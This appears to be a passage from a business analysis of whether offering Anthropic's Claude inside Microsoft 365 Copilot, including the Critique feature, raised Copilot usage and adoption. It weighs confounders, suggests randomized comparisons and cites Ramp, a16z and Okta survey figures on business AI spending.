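Microsoft could measure Critique's effect with records it already has. Suppose employees with access to Critique ran 100,000 Researcher reports a week before the launch and 150,000 three months later, while a similar group without access went from 100,000 to 130,000. About 30,000 of the 50,000 extra reports would probably have been run without Critique, which leaves 20,000 that Critique might explain. Even that number could be too high, because companies in the early-access program also got Claude in Chat and Cowork before other customers.

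Comparing customers who allow Anthropic's models with those who block them would have a similar flaw. A hospital that blocks Claude because of data rules may use Copilot differently from a software company for many reasons unrelated to Critique. Microsoft could avoid this problem by giving Critique to a randomly chosen half of eligible users, then checking which half returned to Researcher more often and which half's employers renewed more seats.

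### Did having several suppliers help?

The case for using several suppliers is stronger than the case for Critique, because Claude reached many more users through Excel, PowerPoint and Chat than through Critique. Microsoft bought access to Claude largely to improve Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint, and satisfaction doubled in roughly the first three quarters that Copilot offered Claude.

The timing doesn't fit perfectly. Seat growth was already accelerating in the last quarter of 2025, when Microsoft still offered Claude mostly to early-access customers who had opted in. Satisfaction kept rising in the summer of 2026, after Microsoft had begun moving agent mode back towards OpenAI. So Claude in particular doesn't seem to have been essential by then. But with OpenAI alone, Microsoft would have had to wait for OpenAI to catch up, and some customers might have left or refused to buy Copilot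 in the meantime.

Surveys of business purchases show that demand for Claude grew quickly, which makes it at least plausible that Copilot customers wanted it. The best-known is the AI Index from Ramp, a corporate card and expense software company. It covers spending by more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an adopter if it pays for any AI model or subscription. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reported that 19.5% paid Anthropic and 35.9% paid OpenAI in January. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic led by April, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%.

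*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives October figures of 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI. These aren't directly comparable with the spring figures because Ramp changed its method in June, as *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains. The Ukrainian report *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) gives 41% and 39% for May. Both are almost seven points higher than in April, probably mostly because of the new method.

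The October figures also show that many businesses buy from both companies. Only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI, so the two groups of customers must overlap:

*44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%*

In February, Ramp asked whether Anthropic was gaining at OpenAI's expense. By October, at least 28.6% of all the businesses were paying both companies, which is half of those that paid for AI at all. This is better news for Microsoft's approach than the low overlap among Foundry customers in the spring.

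But a business that already pays for Claude and ChatGPT may see less need for Copilot, and Ramp's data don't show which effect is larger. Kharazian gave no figure for Microsoft. Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies, and its data leave out many large enterprises, the kind of customer that signs Copilot's biggest deals. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Much of the demand for Claude is therefore for help with programming, which doesn't show that accountants wanted it in Excel.

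Wang and colleagues surveyed a group closer to Copilot's market, 100 senior executives at large companies. Their firm, the venture capital investor a16z, owns shares in OpenAI. In January, 81% of the companies were using or testing models from three or more families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Microsoft 365 Copilot led in workplace chat, although ChatGPT had narrowed the gap. Yet 65% of the companies preferred established suppliers when available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Those advantages would have helped Copilot even if it still ran only on GPT.

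Okta, which sells login software, also found that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business accounts in March but had fewer than half as many as Microsoft 365. The Microsoft figure covers all of Microsoft 365, so it shows how many customers Microsoft can reach with Copilot, not how many have bought it.

Using several suppliers therefore probably raised Copilot adoption somewhat, mainly by giving Copilot a better model for Office work before OpenAI had one. A much better test begins on 9 December, when Microsoft turns Claude on by default for European customers. If their use of Copilot then grows faster than that of American customers, who have had Claude for most of the year, Claude is a likely cause. Microsoft could also compare the EU with the United Kingdom, which doesn't get local data processing, to see whether customers were waiting for Claude or for a guarantee about where their data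 goes.
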